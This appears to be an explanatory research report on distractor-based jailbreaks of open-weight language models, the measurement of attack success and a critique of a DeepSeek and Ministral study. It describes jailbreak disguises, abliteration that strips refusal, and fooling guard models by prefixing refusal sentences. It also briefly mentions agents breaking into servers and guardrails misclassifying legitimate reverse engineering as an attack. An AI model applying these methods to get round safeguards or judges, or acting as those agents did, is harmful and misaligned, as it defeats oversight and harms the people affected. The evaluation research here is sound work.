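# Distractor-based jailbreaks of open-weight language models

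## Refusal training, open-weight models and distractors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A distractor-based jailbreak surrounds the harmful request with other text, and a model that refuses the plain request sometimes answers it in this form. Much of the recent research uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People often call these models open-source, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this term strictly refers to public source code. Some models are both open-weight and open-source.

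How a model learns to refuse helps explain why a word limit or an unrelated document can change whether it refuses.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply y is then a product:

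P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pretraining sets these probabilities by making the model predict huge amounts of text. The model learns to refuse afterwards, in post-training, usually in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, training raises the probability of a refusal after similar requests. In the second, preference training, each example contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training shifts probability from the rejected reply towards the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it.

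OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT and then DPO (Xiao and Aranguri, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026). OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its gpt-oss models, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Large numbers of workers instruct the big proprietary models when and how to refuse, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News.

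Refusal training makes refusals very likely after prompts that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee them after other prompts. The program that runs the model has no code that checks for harm and then declines. It computes probabilities and picks tokens in the same way whether the prompt asks for a bomb recipe or a bread recipe.

The tendency to refuse can be inconsistent even for the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (the amount of randomness in picking tokens) and five random seeds. Another language model then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received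 more than one label across the 20 runs, which would not happen if the model were following an explicit rule.

The figure needs some discounting because it comes from a single-author preprint, counts a move from "refuse" to "partial" as a change, and includes requests for copyrighted text, which were far less stable than any other category. Some of the changes also come from the labelling model rather than the model under test, since two labelling models agreed on 89.1% of replies. The basic finding still holds. In an exploratory analysis directly relevant to distractors, requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable than short ones (a correlation of −0.21).

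There is also evidence that the training mainly affects the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for models in which safety training has mostly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. In the product above, training greatly changes the factors for y₁, y₂ and the next few tokens, but hardly changes the later ones. A reply that opens with an apology will go on to refuse, but if anything makes a different opening more likely, training has done little to make later tokens return to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defences, still treats shallowness as an established property of current models.

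### Three kinds of distractor

Researchers use the word "distractor" for things that have little in common, and their results differ accordingly.

A **framing distractor** disguises the purpose of a request. For example, a user who wants a model to give away the ending of a detective novel might present the question as material for a quiz. Rowney and Ying (2026) tested such distractors on two open-weight models in *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models and Associated Changes in Chain-of-Thought Content*.

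A **formatting distractor** is a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a request for a pancake recipe in at most 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri found this kind in OLMo 2.

A **random distractor** is text unrelated to the request, such as a page on the history of lighthouses placed before a question about the boiling point of water. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents and random chat histories to standard tests. They reasoned that search tools and long conversations already fill real prompts with such material.

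The term "random distractor" comes from Lee and colleagues. The other two labels do not come from the papers; Rowney and Ying write of "distractors", and Xiao and Aranguri of "benign distractors". This report uses all three labels to keep the results separate, because the distractors differ in whether they disguise the purpose of a request. A framing distractor changes what the request appears to be for, and might well fool a human reader. A word limit or a page about lighthouses leaves the purpose clear, so if a model's refusals fail there, it is much harder to attribute the failure to a misunderstanding.

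### Where the idea came from

The idea of distraction began with arithmetic problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school maths problems and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. One problem describes the ages of two girls, Jessica and Claire, and asks for Jessica's. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years earlier, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

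OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model, prompted to work step by step, scored 95% on the original problems. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered its accuracy to 72.4%, and it answered every variation correctly for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8%.

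*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant or random context slightly lowered the score of the correct answer, but not in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and that related context could even help. Extra text therefore does not always make answers worse. Also, a distractor that makes a model get a sum wrong impairs its ability to answer, whereas one that stops it from refusing leaves that ability intact.

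*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) linked distractors to refusal in the same year. It tested 30 jailbreak methods on closed models, including one called "distractors", which consists of many random requests written in a row. This comes closest to a random distractor, except that each piece of added text is itself an instruction to carry out. With this method, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 44% of 32 harmful prompts and Claude v1.3 to 47%, compared with 3% and 0% for the plain requests. The higher percentages represent 14 and 15 answers, so the exact values mean little, but the gap is large. Restricting the style of the answer, an early method similar to the formatting distractor, had a smaller effect, with rates of 22% and 25%.

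Wei and colleagues are better known for the two explanations they proposed.

*Competing objectives.* Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. Reinforcement learning in the style of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, builds the conflict into its formula, which rewards good replies, penalizes drifting from the model as it was before this training, and includes a term for continuing to predict ordinary text well. A prompt can exploit the conflict by making a refusal score badly on the other aims. Wei and colleagues tested this by reversing the added instructions in one of their attacks. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 25% to zero, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

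*Mismatched generalization* occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore handle many unusual prompts for which it has never seen an example of refusal, and it may answer them competently and without restraint. In a comparison of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in a certain text encoding, so the encoding was useless as an attack. GPT-4 was capable enough to follow them, but its safety training did not cover the encoding, and its refusals were weaker than for the same requests in plain English.

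Wei and colleagues proposed both as hypotheses and conceded that, with closed models, they could confirm them only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also takes the two as its starting point.

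Both of these later papers classify a harmful request presented as educational under competing objectives, a category that would cover many framing distractors. A word limit is harder to classify. The pressure to obey a simple instruction may outweigh the pressure to refuse, or the safety examples may rarely have included word limits, so that the prompt falls outside what the model learned to refuse. The model's behavior would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires changing the training. A third possibility is that the preference data rewarded harmful answers, and Xiao and Aranguri present evidence of this for OLMo 2.

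*Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) links these strands by citing research on distractibility as a motive for an automated attack on both open and proprietary models.

### What open weights change

A company that keeps a closed model on its own servers can screen prompts and replies with a guard model (a separate classifier for harmful content), watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a bad version. With open weights, the user controls the deployment, so the developer can no longer do most of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Nobody monitors use centrally. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards,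 and thousands of text models modified for that purpose already exist.

No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, it restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss, and it acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

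The most direct way to remove refusal from a model is abliteration, which edits the model's weights. It works because refusal depends, to a first approximation, on a single direction in the model's internal activations. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defences against abliteration, describes it as one closed-form edit, meaning that a formula gives the new weights without further training. WXXI News reports that automated tools can do this in minutes, and that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later put the number at more than 8,000. These counts of listings do not show how many people use the models or for what.

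Some of that use is legitimate. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation after OpenAI agents broke into its servers in 2026, because the guardrails of leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

### Why failures at the prompt still matter

Distractors that sometimes get past refusal probably matter very little to a determined attacker with a copy of the model, because anyone with the weights can remove refusal entirely.

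But many people use open-weight models through a website or app that someone else runs, where they can only enter prompts, as with a closed model. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that companies building on the model may need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. If a company adds none, a prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals faces no other barrier.

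*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. The point about skill is weaker now that there are tools that need only two lines of instructions and an inexpensive laptop. The point about incentive holds up better, and it matters most for formatting distractors, because people often add word limits to their requests. Xiao and Aranguri argue that ordinary use probably triggers the failure they found, and that standard safety tests miss it because those tests present harmful requests on their own. They drew their 120 test prompts from a collection of real user prompts, so people do write such combinations, though how often is unclear. The user must still ask for something harmful, but can bypass the refusal by accident.

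The last reason is that open models are easier to study. Xiao and Aranguri could trace the failure in OLMo 2 to particular training examples, and check the result by retraining, because the Allen Institute publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions as well as its final weights. The weights alone would not have been enough. People still disagree about whether openness helps safety on balance. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies argued that open models allow people to find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers can study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones. But researchers studying distractors have had little choice but to use open models. Rowney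 and Ying wanted to extend their analysis of models' written reasoning to proprietary systems and could not, because those systems keep the reasoning hidden.

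## How studies decide that a jailbreak succeeded

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which a judge rules that the model gave the requested harmful help. Studies can use this name for results based on different criteria. Wei and colleagues counted on-topic answers in their jailbreak tests, but a looser study could count every reply that didn't contain a refusal, and a stricter one could count only replies that would help someone do harm. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the rate as much as the choice of attack.

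### What the rate counts

Studies use at least four standards for success. The loosest counts any reply that contains no refusal. Some studies require unsafe content, meaning text that breaks a content policy whether or not it answers the request. A stricter standard requires a specific answer to the request. The strictest requires an answer that is specific and correct enough for someone to act on.

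Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe a reply that doesn't refuse a harmful request, and even gleefully agrees to help, but then offers no help. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found something similar when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and translated the replies back. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna-7B replies they reviewed, the model had only translated the request into English.

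The right standard depends on the harm. A harassing letter does damage even if it is vague or inaccurate, but instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they are specific and at least partly right.

The rate also depends on whether a study counts replies or requests. Suppose a researcher asks ten harmful questions five times each, and every question gets one harmful answer. The rate is 20% of replies but 100% of requests. Many studies count requests, and treat a request as a success if any reply to it passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

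1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being counted as a success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. A study that tries many distractors on each request and keeps the best result will therefore report a higher success rate than one that tries a single distractor, even if the distractors have no effect.

### What each judge reads

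The judging method that takes the least compute is to search the reply for phrases from a list of refusals. A program counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none, without looking at the request. According to *HarmBench* (2024), this was the original method for AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

Keyword matching can badly misjudge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. The translation attack had the highest success rate of the eight under keyword matching (96.0%) but the lowest (2.7%) when a language model graded the replies for specific and convincing help. Keyword matching can also miss real successes, because it counts a reply that apologizes and then explains everything as a refusal.

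Guard models can also serve as judges. Llama Guard 3 is a Llama model fine-tuned to screen content, available with 1 or 8 billion parameters. It reads a prompt, with or without the reply, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category of harm if unsafe. Its classification comes closest to the unsafe-content standard.

Llama Guard's accuracy depends heavily on which replies it judges. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger version caught 62% of the harmful replies in one test set and 51% in another. Studies disagree about how often Llama Guard flags harmless replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints an older comparison of judges, chose the original Llama Guard because it had the lowest false positive rate of six candidates, while *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard marked many harmless replies as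 unsafe. These studies used different replies, and probably different versions of Llama Guard.

A general language model can also act as a judge if given written instructions, and it can output a yes or no, or a score. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of replies, while the smaller Llama-3-8B often refused to grade. *GuidedBench* (2025) compared three such judges with two human experts on 700 replies. Agreement between a judge and an expert ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%, and the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%.

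The HarmBench grader is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on GPT-4's labels. Given the harmful request and the reply, it outputs "yes" if the reply carries out the request and "no" if it doesn't.

StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, also reads the request and the reply, but it gives three ratings. One is whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no). The others rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5, which the method rescales to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

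score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, which are rescaled to 1 and 0.5, scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Researchers can give the grading instructions to any capable language model or use a small trained grader based on Gemma 2B. Many then count scores above 0.5 as successes, which discards some information. For example, an average score of 0.5 gives a success rate of 50% if half the replies score 1 and half score 0, but zero if every reply scores exactly 0.5.

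Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with human labellers. Five labellers rated 1,361 replies, produced with 17 jailbreak methods and four models, on a scale later converted to 0–1. On average, keyword matching scored replies 0.48 higher than the labellers did, while the HarmBench grader and StrongREJECT with written instructions each scored them about 0.01 higher. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order (a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench and 0.85 for StrongREJECT). StrongREJECT is the researchers' own grader, but the rival HarmBench grader did almost as well, so the result does not look like favouritism.

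Neither grader checks whether the instructions in a reply would work. "Convincing" describes how the text reads, and a fluent answer can be wrong. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. Success rates from these graders are therefore weak evidence of how many answers someone could act on.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

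A judge makes two kinds of error. It flags some safe replies (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). If the true share of harmful replies is t, the observed share is

observed = (share of harmful replies caught) × t + (share of safe replies flagged) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed − share of safe replies flagged) / (share of harmful replies caught − share of safe replies flagged)

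Suppose a judge flags 4% of safe replies and 90% of harmful ones, and a study reports a success rate of 10%. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 7%. Out of 100 replies, about 7 are harmful, and the judge flags about 6 of them. It also flags about 4 of the 93 safe replies, so more than a third of the apparent successes are false positives.

False positives matter most when the true rate is low. With the same judge, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of about 1%, and a model that never gave harmful help would still have an observed rate of 4%. An observed 50% means a true rate of about 53%, because at that level missed harmful replies outnumber false positives. The correction requires both error rates. If the judge caught only 62% of harmful replies, as Llama Guard 3 did in one of the tests above, an observed 10% would mean a true rate of about 10%, because the two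 errors would nearly cancel out.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a sample of replies with human labels, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final confidence interval. Xiao and Aranguri compared their OLMo 2 judge with human labels. The agreement rate alone is not enough, because when most replies have the same label, a judge can agree with people often without being able to tell harmful replies from safe ones. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of the replies from DeepSeek-7B, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.145 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

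*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers should not assume a judge makes the same errors on every model. The same problem arises when they compare prompts with and without a distractor. In the earlier example, suppose the true rate is 7% in both conditions, but the distractor makes replies odd enough that the judge flags 8% of the safe ones instead of 4%. The observed rate would rise from 10% to almost 14%, so the distractor would appear to work even though the model gave no more harmful help.

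*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment of automated judges. People labelled 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench grader, did only slightly better on average than random guessing.

This result is not directly comparable with the 90% agreement in other studies because the samples differ. People labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals that raise agreement elsewhere. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these flagged replies harmful, or 22%, although the percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round. Some of the attacks generate thousands of replies per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a false positive,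 so the 22% should not be applied to a study that takes one reply per prompt. The result does show that a judge can do well on ordinary replies and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

### When the added text misleads the judge

A distractor may affect the judge as well as the model if the judge sees the whole prompt. A framing distractor that makes a harmful request look like research for a quiz may lead the judge to mark a harmful answer as safe, and the study would then underestimate the attack's success rate. A random distractor could also affect the judge by making the request harder to find in a long prompt.

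*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses a design that can detect this. It gives guard models, including Llama Guard 3, the same query and reply twice, once unchanged and once with five retrieved documents added to the query. Any change in the verdict must come from the added documents or from randomness in the guard. Retrieved documents are usually related to the query, so they are not quite random distractors, but a distractor study could test its judge the same way.

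The simplest precaution is to show the judge the original request without the distractor, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with its human labellers. This does not solve the problem entirely, because a distractor also changes the reply. Nguyen and colleagues tested a framing distractor that sets the request in a science-fiction story. One trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the language-model grader found 56. The disagreement alone does not show which was right. A word limit could also lower a reply's specificity score, even if the model complied fully, because a shorter reply has less room for detail.

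Refusal phrases in a reply can also mislead a judge. Feng and colleagues examined two datasets used to train guard models. In one, WildGuardMix, 10,651 replies to harmful prompts contained a refusal, and all were labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof that a reply is safe.

Nine guard models were tested on replies that people had labelled harmful, with a stock refusal sentence added to the start and the harmful text left unchanged. A reply counted as a failure if any of three such sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, the test was repeated with three sentences that contained no refusal, one of them a statement about the capital of France.

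WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict on 37.72% of the harmful replies when refusal sentences were added, compared with 0.71% when control sentences were added. It had caught only 67% of the harmful replies without these additions, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on only 6.38% of the replies (18) with refusals, compared with 4.26% (12) with control sentences. The rates for its 1-billion-parameter version were 18.09% and 4.61%. The 8B model's rate rose to 10.64% when the refusal came at the end of the reply.

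Feng and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in seven guards, which reduced the guards' average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44% with little loss of accuracy on unaltered replies.

The refusals in this experiment were artificial, and the study does not show how often a real model refuses and then helps anyway. Much more of Llama Guard 3 8B's error comes from harmful replies that it misses even without an added sentence. But if a distractor weakens a refusal without removing it, the model might well produce such mixed replies, which both keyword matching and some guards would count as safe.

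### The four comparisons a test needs

To show that a distractor weakens refusal, a study needs results for a harmful request and a harmless one, each with and without the distractor.

Testing the plain harmful request shows how often the model would have complied without the distractor, but the plain request needs as many attempts as the version with the distractor. Nguyen and colleagues found no successes when they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B once each. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model grader marked at least one response as a success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A study that compared one plain attempt with 100 distractor attempts would have attributed all of these successes to the distractor.

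The harmless requests help explain a change in results on the harmful ones. If the judge flags more replies to harmless requests when the distractor is added, part of the apparent effect on harmful requests may be judge error. If the answers to harmless requests get worse, the distractor is impairing the model in general, which is a particular concern with random distractors. If the model refuses harmless and harmful requests equally often, its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful.

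Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* how much a study can miss if it doesn't include harmless requests. They tested encoding rather than distractors. In encoding, an attacker disguises a request by changing its characters, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. They gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and measured the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

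On plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the lookalike letters it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. With the same letters, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. On harmful requests alone, both models would have looked very safe, and Llama slightly safer.

The encoded prompts also contained a sentence announcing the encoding. Zhang and colleagues put the same sentence in front of ordinary text to separate its effect from the effect of the changed letters. This test is the part of their study most like a distractor experiment, because it adds text and leaves the request readable. The table gives the refusal rates.

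| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, with added sentence | Harmless, plain | Harmless, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 99% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 16% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 37% | 60% | 1% | 12% |

One misleading sentence made Llama refuse most harmless requests but hardly affected Qwen. Added text can therefore increase refusal as well as reduce it, depending on the model. The misleading sentence probably made the prompts look suspicious, whereas a framing distractor is meant to make them look innocent.

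Testing a model on harmless requests can also reveal improvements. Tülu 3's developers published versions of the model from three stages of post-training. Between the first and last stages, its refusal rate on encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a drop that could be chance. Its harm gap on the same encoding rose from 20 to 46 points because it refused far fewer harmless requests.

The encoding results call for some caution because the main comparison uses a single encoding, and with another one Llama kept a gap of 18 points. The judge's instructions were also to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant. Two independent annotators checked a sample of encoded replies and put 63% and 49% of these "refusals" in that category. Llama's 99% therefore includes replies in which the model did not decline anything. For the lookalike letters, Zhang and colleagues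 found that leaving out repeated requests barely changed the harm gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a judge that was supposed to detect successful jailbreaks. On harmless requests with no attack, it classified 61% to 70% of replies as successful jailbreaks, depending on the model. On harmful requests, its success rate was within one percentage point of the share of replies that weren't refusals. The judge was measuring compliance, and they decided not to report any attack success rates.

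## The prompt experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Ministral-8B

Rowney and Ying tested whether framing distractors could get two small open-weight models to answer harmful requests. Their paper, a three-page student abstract, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

The experiment used 50 randomly generated templates, each containing framing distractors and a slot for a request. Filling the slots with harmful instructions from AdvBench produced about 5,000 prompts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410. Based on the replies, Llama Guard 3 classified about 7.5% of the trials on the DeepSeek model and about 13.4% of those on Ministral as successful jailbreaks.

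The attack requires no access to a model's weights and no automated search for an effective prompt, and the same template can hold a request on any subject. Rowney and Ying conclude that such attacks are exceedingly easy to use. They also gave both models harmless instructions, plain and disguised, and analysed the words in the models' reasoning, but they do not report how often the judge flagged the replies.

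### The two models

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before its final answer. Rowney and Ying sometimes shorten its name to "DeepSeek-R1", which is the name of a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the smaller model by fine-tuning a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on reasoning text generated by R1.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refuses harmful requests much less often than DeepSeek-R1. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on the 310 harmful requests that accompany the StrongREJECT grader, without any jailbreak. Llama Guard judged 84.7% of R1's replies safe, but only 36.4% of the distilled model's. A jailbreak's success rate on the distilled model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on R1.

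Rowney and Ying also call Ministral a reasoning model, which seems to be a mistake. Mistral's *Model Card for Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410* describes it as an "instruct fine-tuned model" and mentions no reasoning mode. The card's prompt format puts the assistant's response directly after the user's message. Like most chat models, Ministral can write out its steps if a prompt asks for them, and Rowney and Ying may have treated such text as its chain of thought, but they do not explain why they call it a reasoning model. The apparent mistake hardly affects the success rate, but it matters more for their analysis of the models' reasoning.

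### From one attempt to ten

A rate of 7.5% may sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten tries were independent, so that the result of one gave no information about the others, the chance of at least one success with the DeepSeek model would be

1 − (1 − 0.075)^10 = 1 − 0.925^10 ≈ 54%

For Ministral it would be 1 − 0.866^10, or about 76%.

These figures are probably too high for ten tries at the same request, because models answer some requests more readily than others. Suppose that half of the requests always fail and the other half succeed 15% of the time, which still averages 7.5%. Ten tries would then succeed for 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, of the second half, which is about 40% of all requests. In the most extreme case, 7.5% of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so ten tries succeed no more often than one.

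Jiang and colleagues found strong dependence of this kind in the same DeepSeek model. They gave it 60 plain harmful requests five times each, and 35.3% of the replies were safe. All five replies were safe for nine of the 60 requests (15.0%). If the replies had been independent, this would have happened for about 0.5% of the requests (0.353^5).

Tries that share a template are also likely to succeed or fail together, since a template that works on one request may well work on others. Suppose five of the 50 templates work three times out of four and the other 45 never work. The average is again 7.5%. Someone who picked one template at random and used it ten times would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, because only one template in ten ever works. With ten different templates, the chance would be about 57%. Real templates probably differ less sharply. But Rowney and Ying do not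 give rates for individual templates or requests, so the ten-try rate for the DeepSeek model could be almost anywhere between 7.5% and the mid-fifties.

### How uncertain the two rates are

The shared templates also make the two rates less precise than they would be with 5,000 independent trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the DeepSeek model would be 6.8% to 8.2%. But each template appears in about 100 prompts, so those results are not independent evidence of how well templates of this kind work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on statistics for model tests, explains that if the results within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation. In that limiting case, the experiment would have 50 observations.

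A standard formula covers the cases in between. If m prompts share each template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts with the same template, then

effective number of trials = total number of trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table applies this to 5,000 trials with m = 100. The values of ρ are assumptions, because the paper does not give the information needed to estimate ρ.

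| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Effective number of trials | 95% interval, DeepSeek model | 95% interval, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 6.8% to 8.2% | 12.5% to 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 459 | 5.1% to 9.9% | 10.3% to 16.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2% to 14.8% | 4.0% to 22.8% |

Even a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1 more than triples the width of the intervals. At that correlation, adding 5,000 prompts from the same templates would raise the effective number of trials only from 459 to 478, whereas adding 5,000 prompts from 50 new templates would double it to 917.

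The intervals in the last row are rough because the usual formula works badly with so few observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. With the full results, it would be better to resample whole groups, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does. Here that would mean drawing 50 templates at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the success rate from all their prompts, and doing this many times to see how much the rate varies.

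The difference between the two models may be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Both models apparently received the same templates, so comparing the models template by template would remove much of the variation between templates. Rowney and Ying report neither this comparison nor any interval.

### The missing rate for plain requests

A more serious problem is that Rowney and Ying report a success rate only for disguised requests, so the 7.5% does not show whether the distractors made harmful replies more or less common.

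They may have assumed that the compliance rate for plain requests was close to zero. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), which introduced AdvBench, states that most aligned models would not produce such content if asked directly. In its tests, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 plain requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

The small DeepSeek model is far more compliant. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) gave it 50 plain AdvBench requests, and Llama Guard 3 judged 60% of the replies unsafe. That is eight times the rate Rowney and Ying found with distractors, using the same model, source of requests and judge. Two established jailbreak methods raised the 60% rate only to 64% and 66%, presumably because the model refused so few plain requests. On Qwen3-14B, the same methods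 raised the rate from 4% to 84% and 92%.

Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The small DeepSeek model gave unsafe replies 63.6% of the time on their 310 plain requests and 50.4% of the time on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of already disguised requests. The full R1 gave unsafe replies more often on the disguised requests, at 37.2% compared with 15.3% on the plain ones. The two collections contain different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a disguise helps an attacker mainly when the model would otherwise refuse.

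Differences in method could explain part of the gap between 60% and 7.5%. For example, Rowney and Ying do not say whether the judge read the chain of thought as well as the final answer, which can change the result a lot. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated the two parts separately for the DeepSeek-R1 family, 36.5% of the final answers to the StrongREJECT requests were unsafe, which is still well above 7.5%. In another 22.4% of cases, only the chain of thought was unsafe, so counting unsafe content in either part would have given 58.9%.

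The rate of harmful replies also depends on the questions. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the same small model gave harmful replies only about 3% of the time to Chinese-language questions about risks such as discrimination.

None of these studies used Rowney and Ying's exact requests and settings, so a direct comparison is still needed. But on this evidence, the 7.5% does not show that framing distractors weaken refusal in the DeepSeek model. The distractors may well have made harmful replies less common, perhaps because the model lost track of the request in a complicated prompt. The judge may also have misclassified harmful replies as harmless because it saw the disguised prompt.

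This experiment did not compare jailbroken requests with direct ones, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that comparison for the full R1. The model gave harmful replies to 30.0% of HarmBench requests when asked directly and to 72.5% with a jailbreak, so the attack raised the rate by 42.5 percentage points.

A plain rate for Ministral is harder to find. Ministral's model card lists scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills, but none for safety. An older model from the same company, Mistral 7B v0.3, refused only 37% of plain harmful requests in the encoding study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. If Ministral is similar, its plain rate could also exceed the 13.4% that Rowney and Ying measured with distractors.

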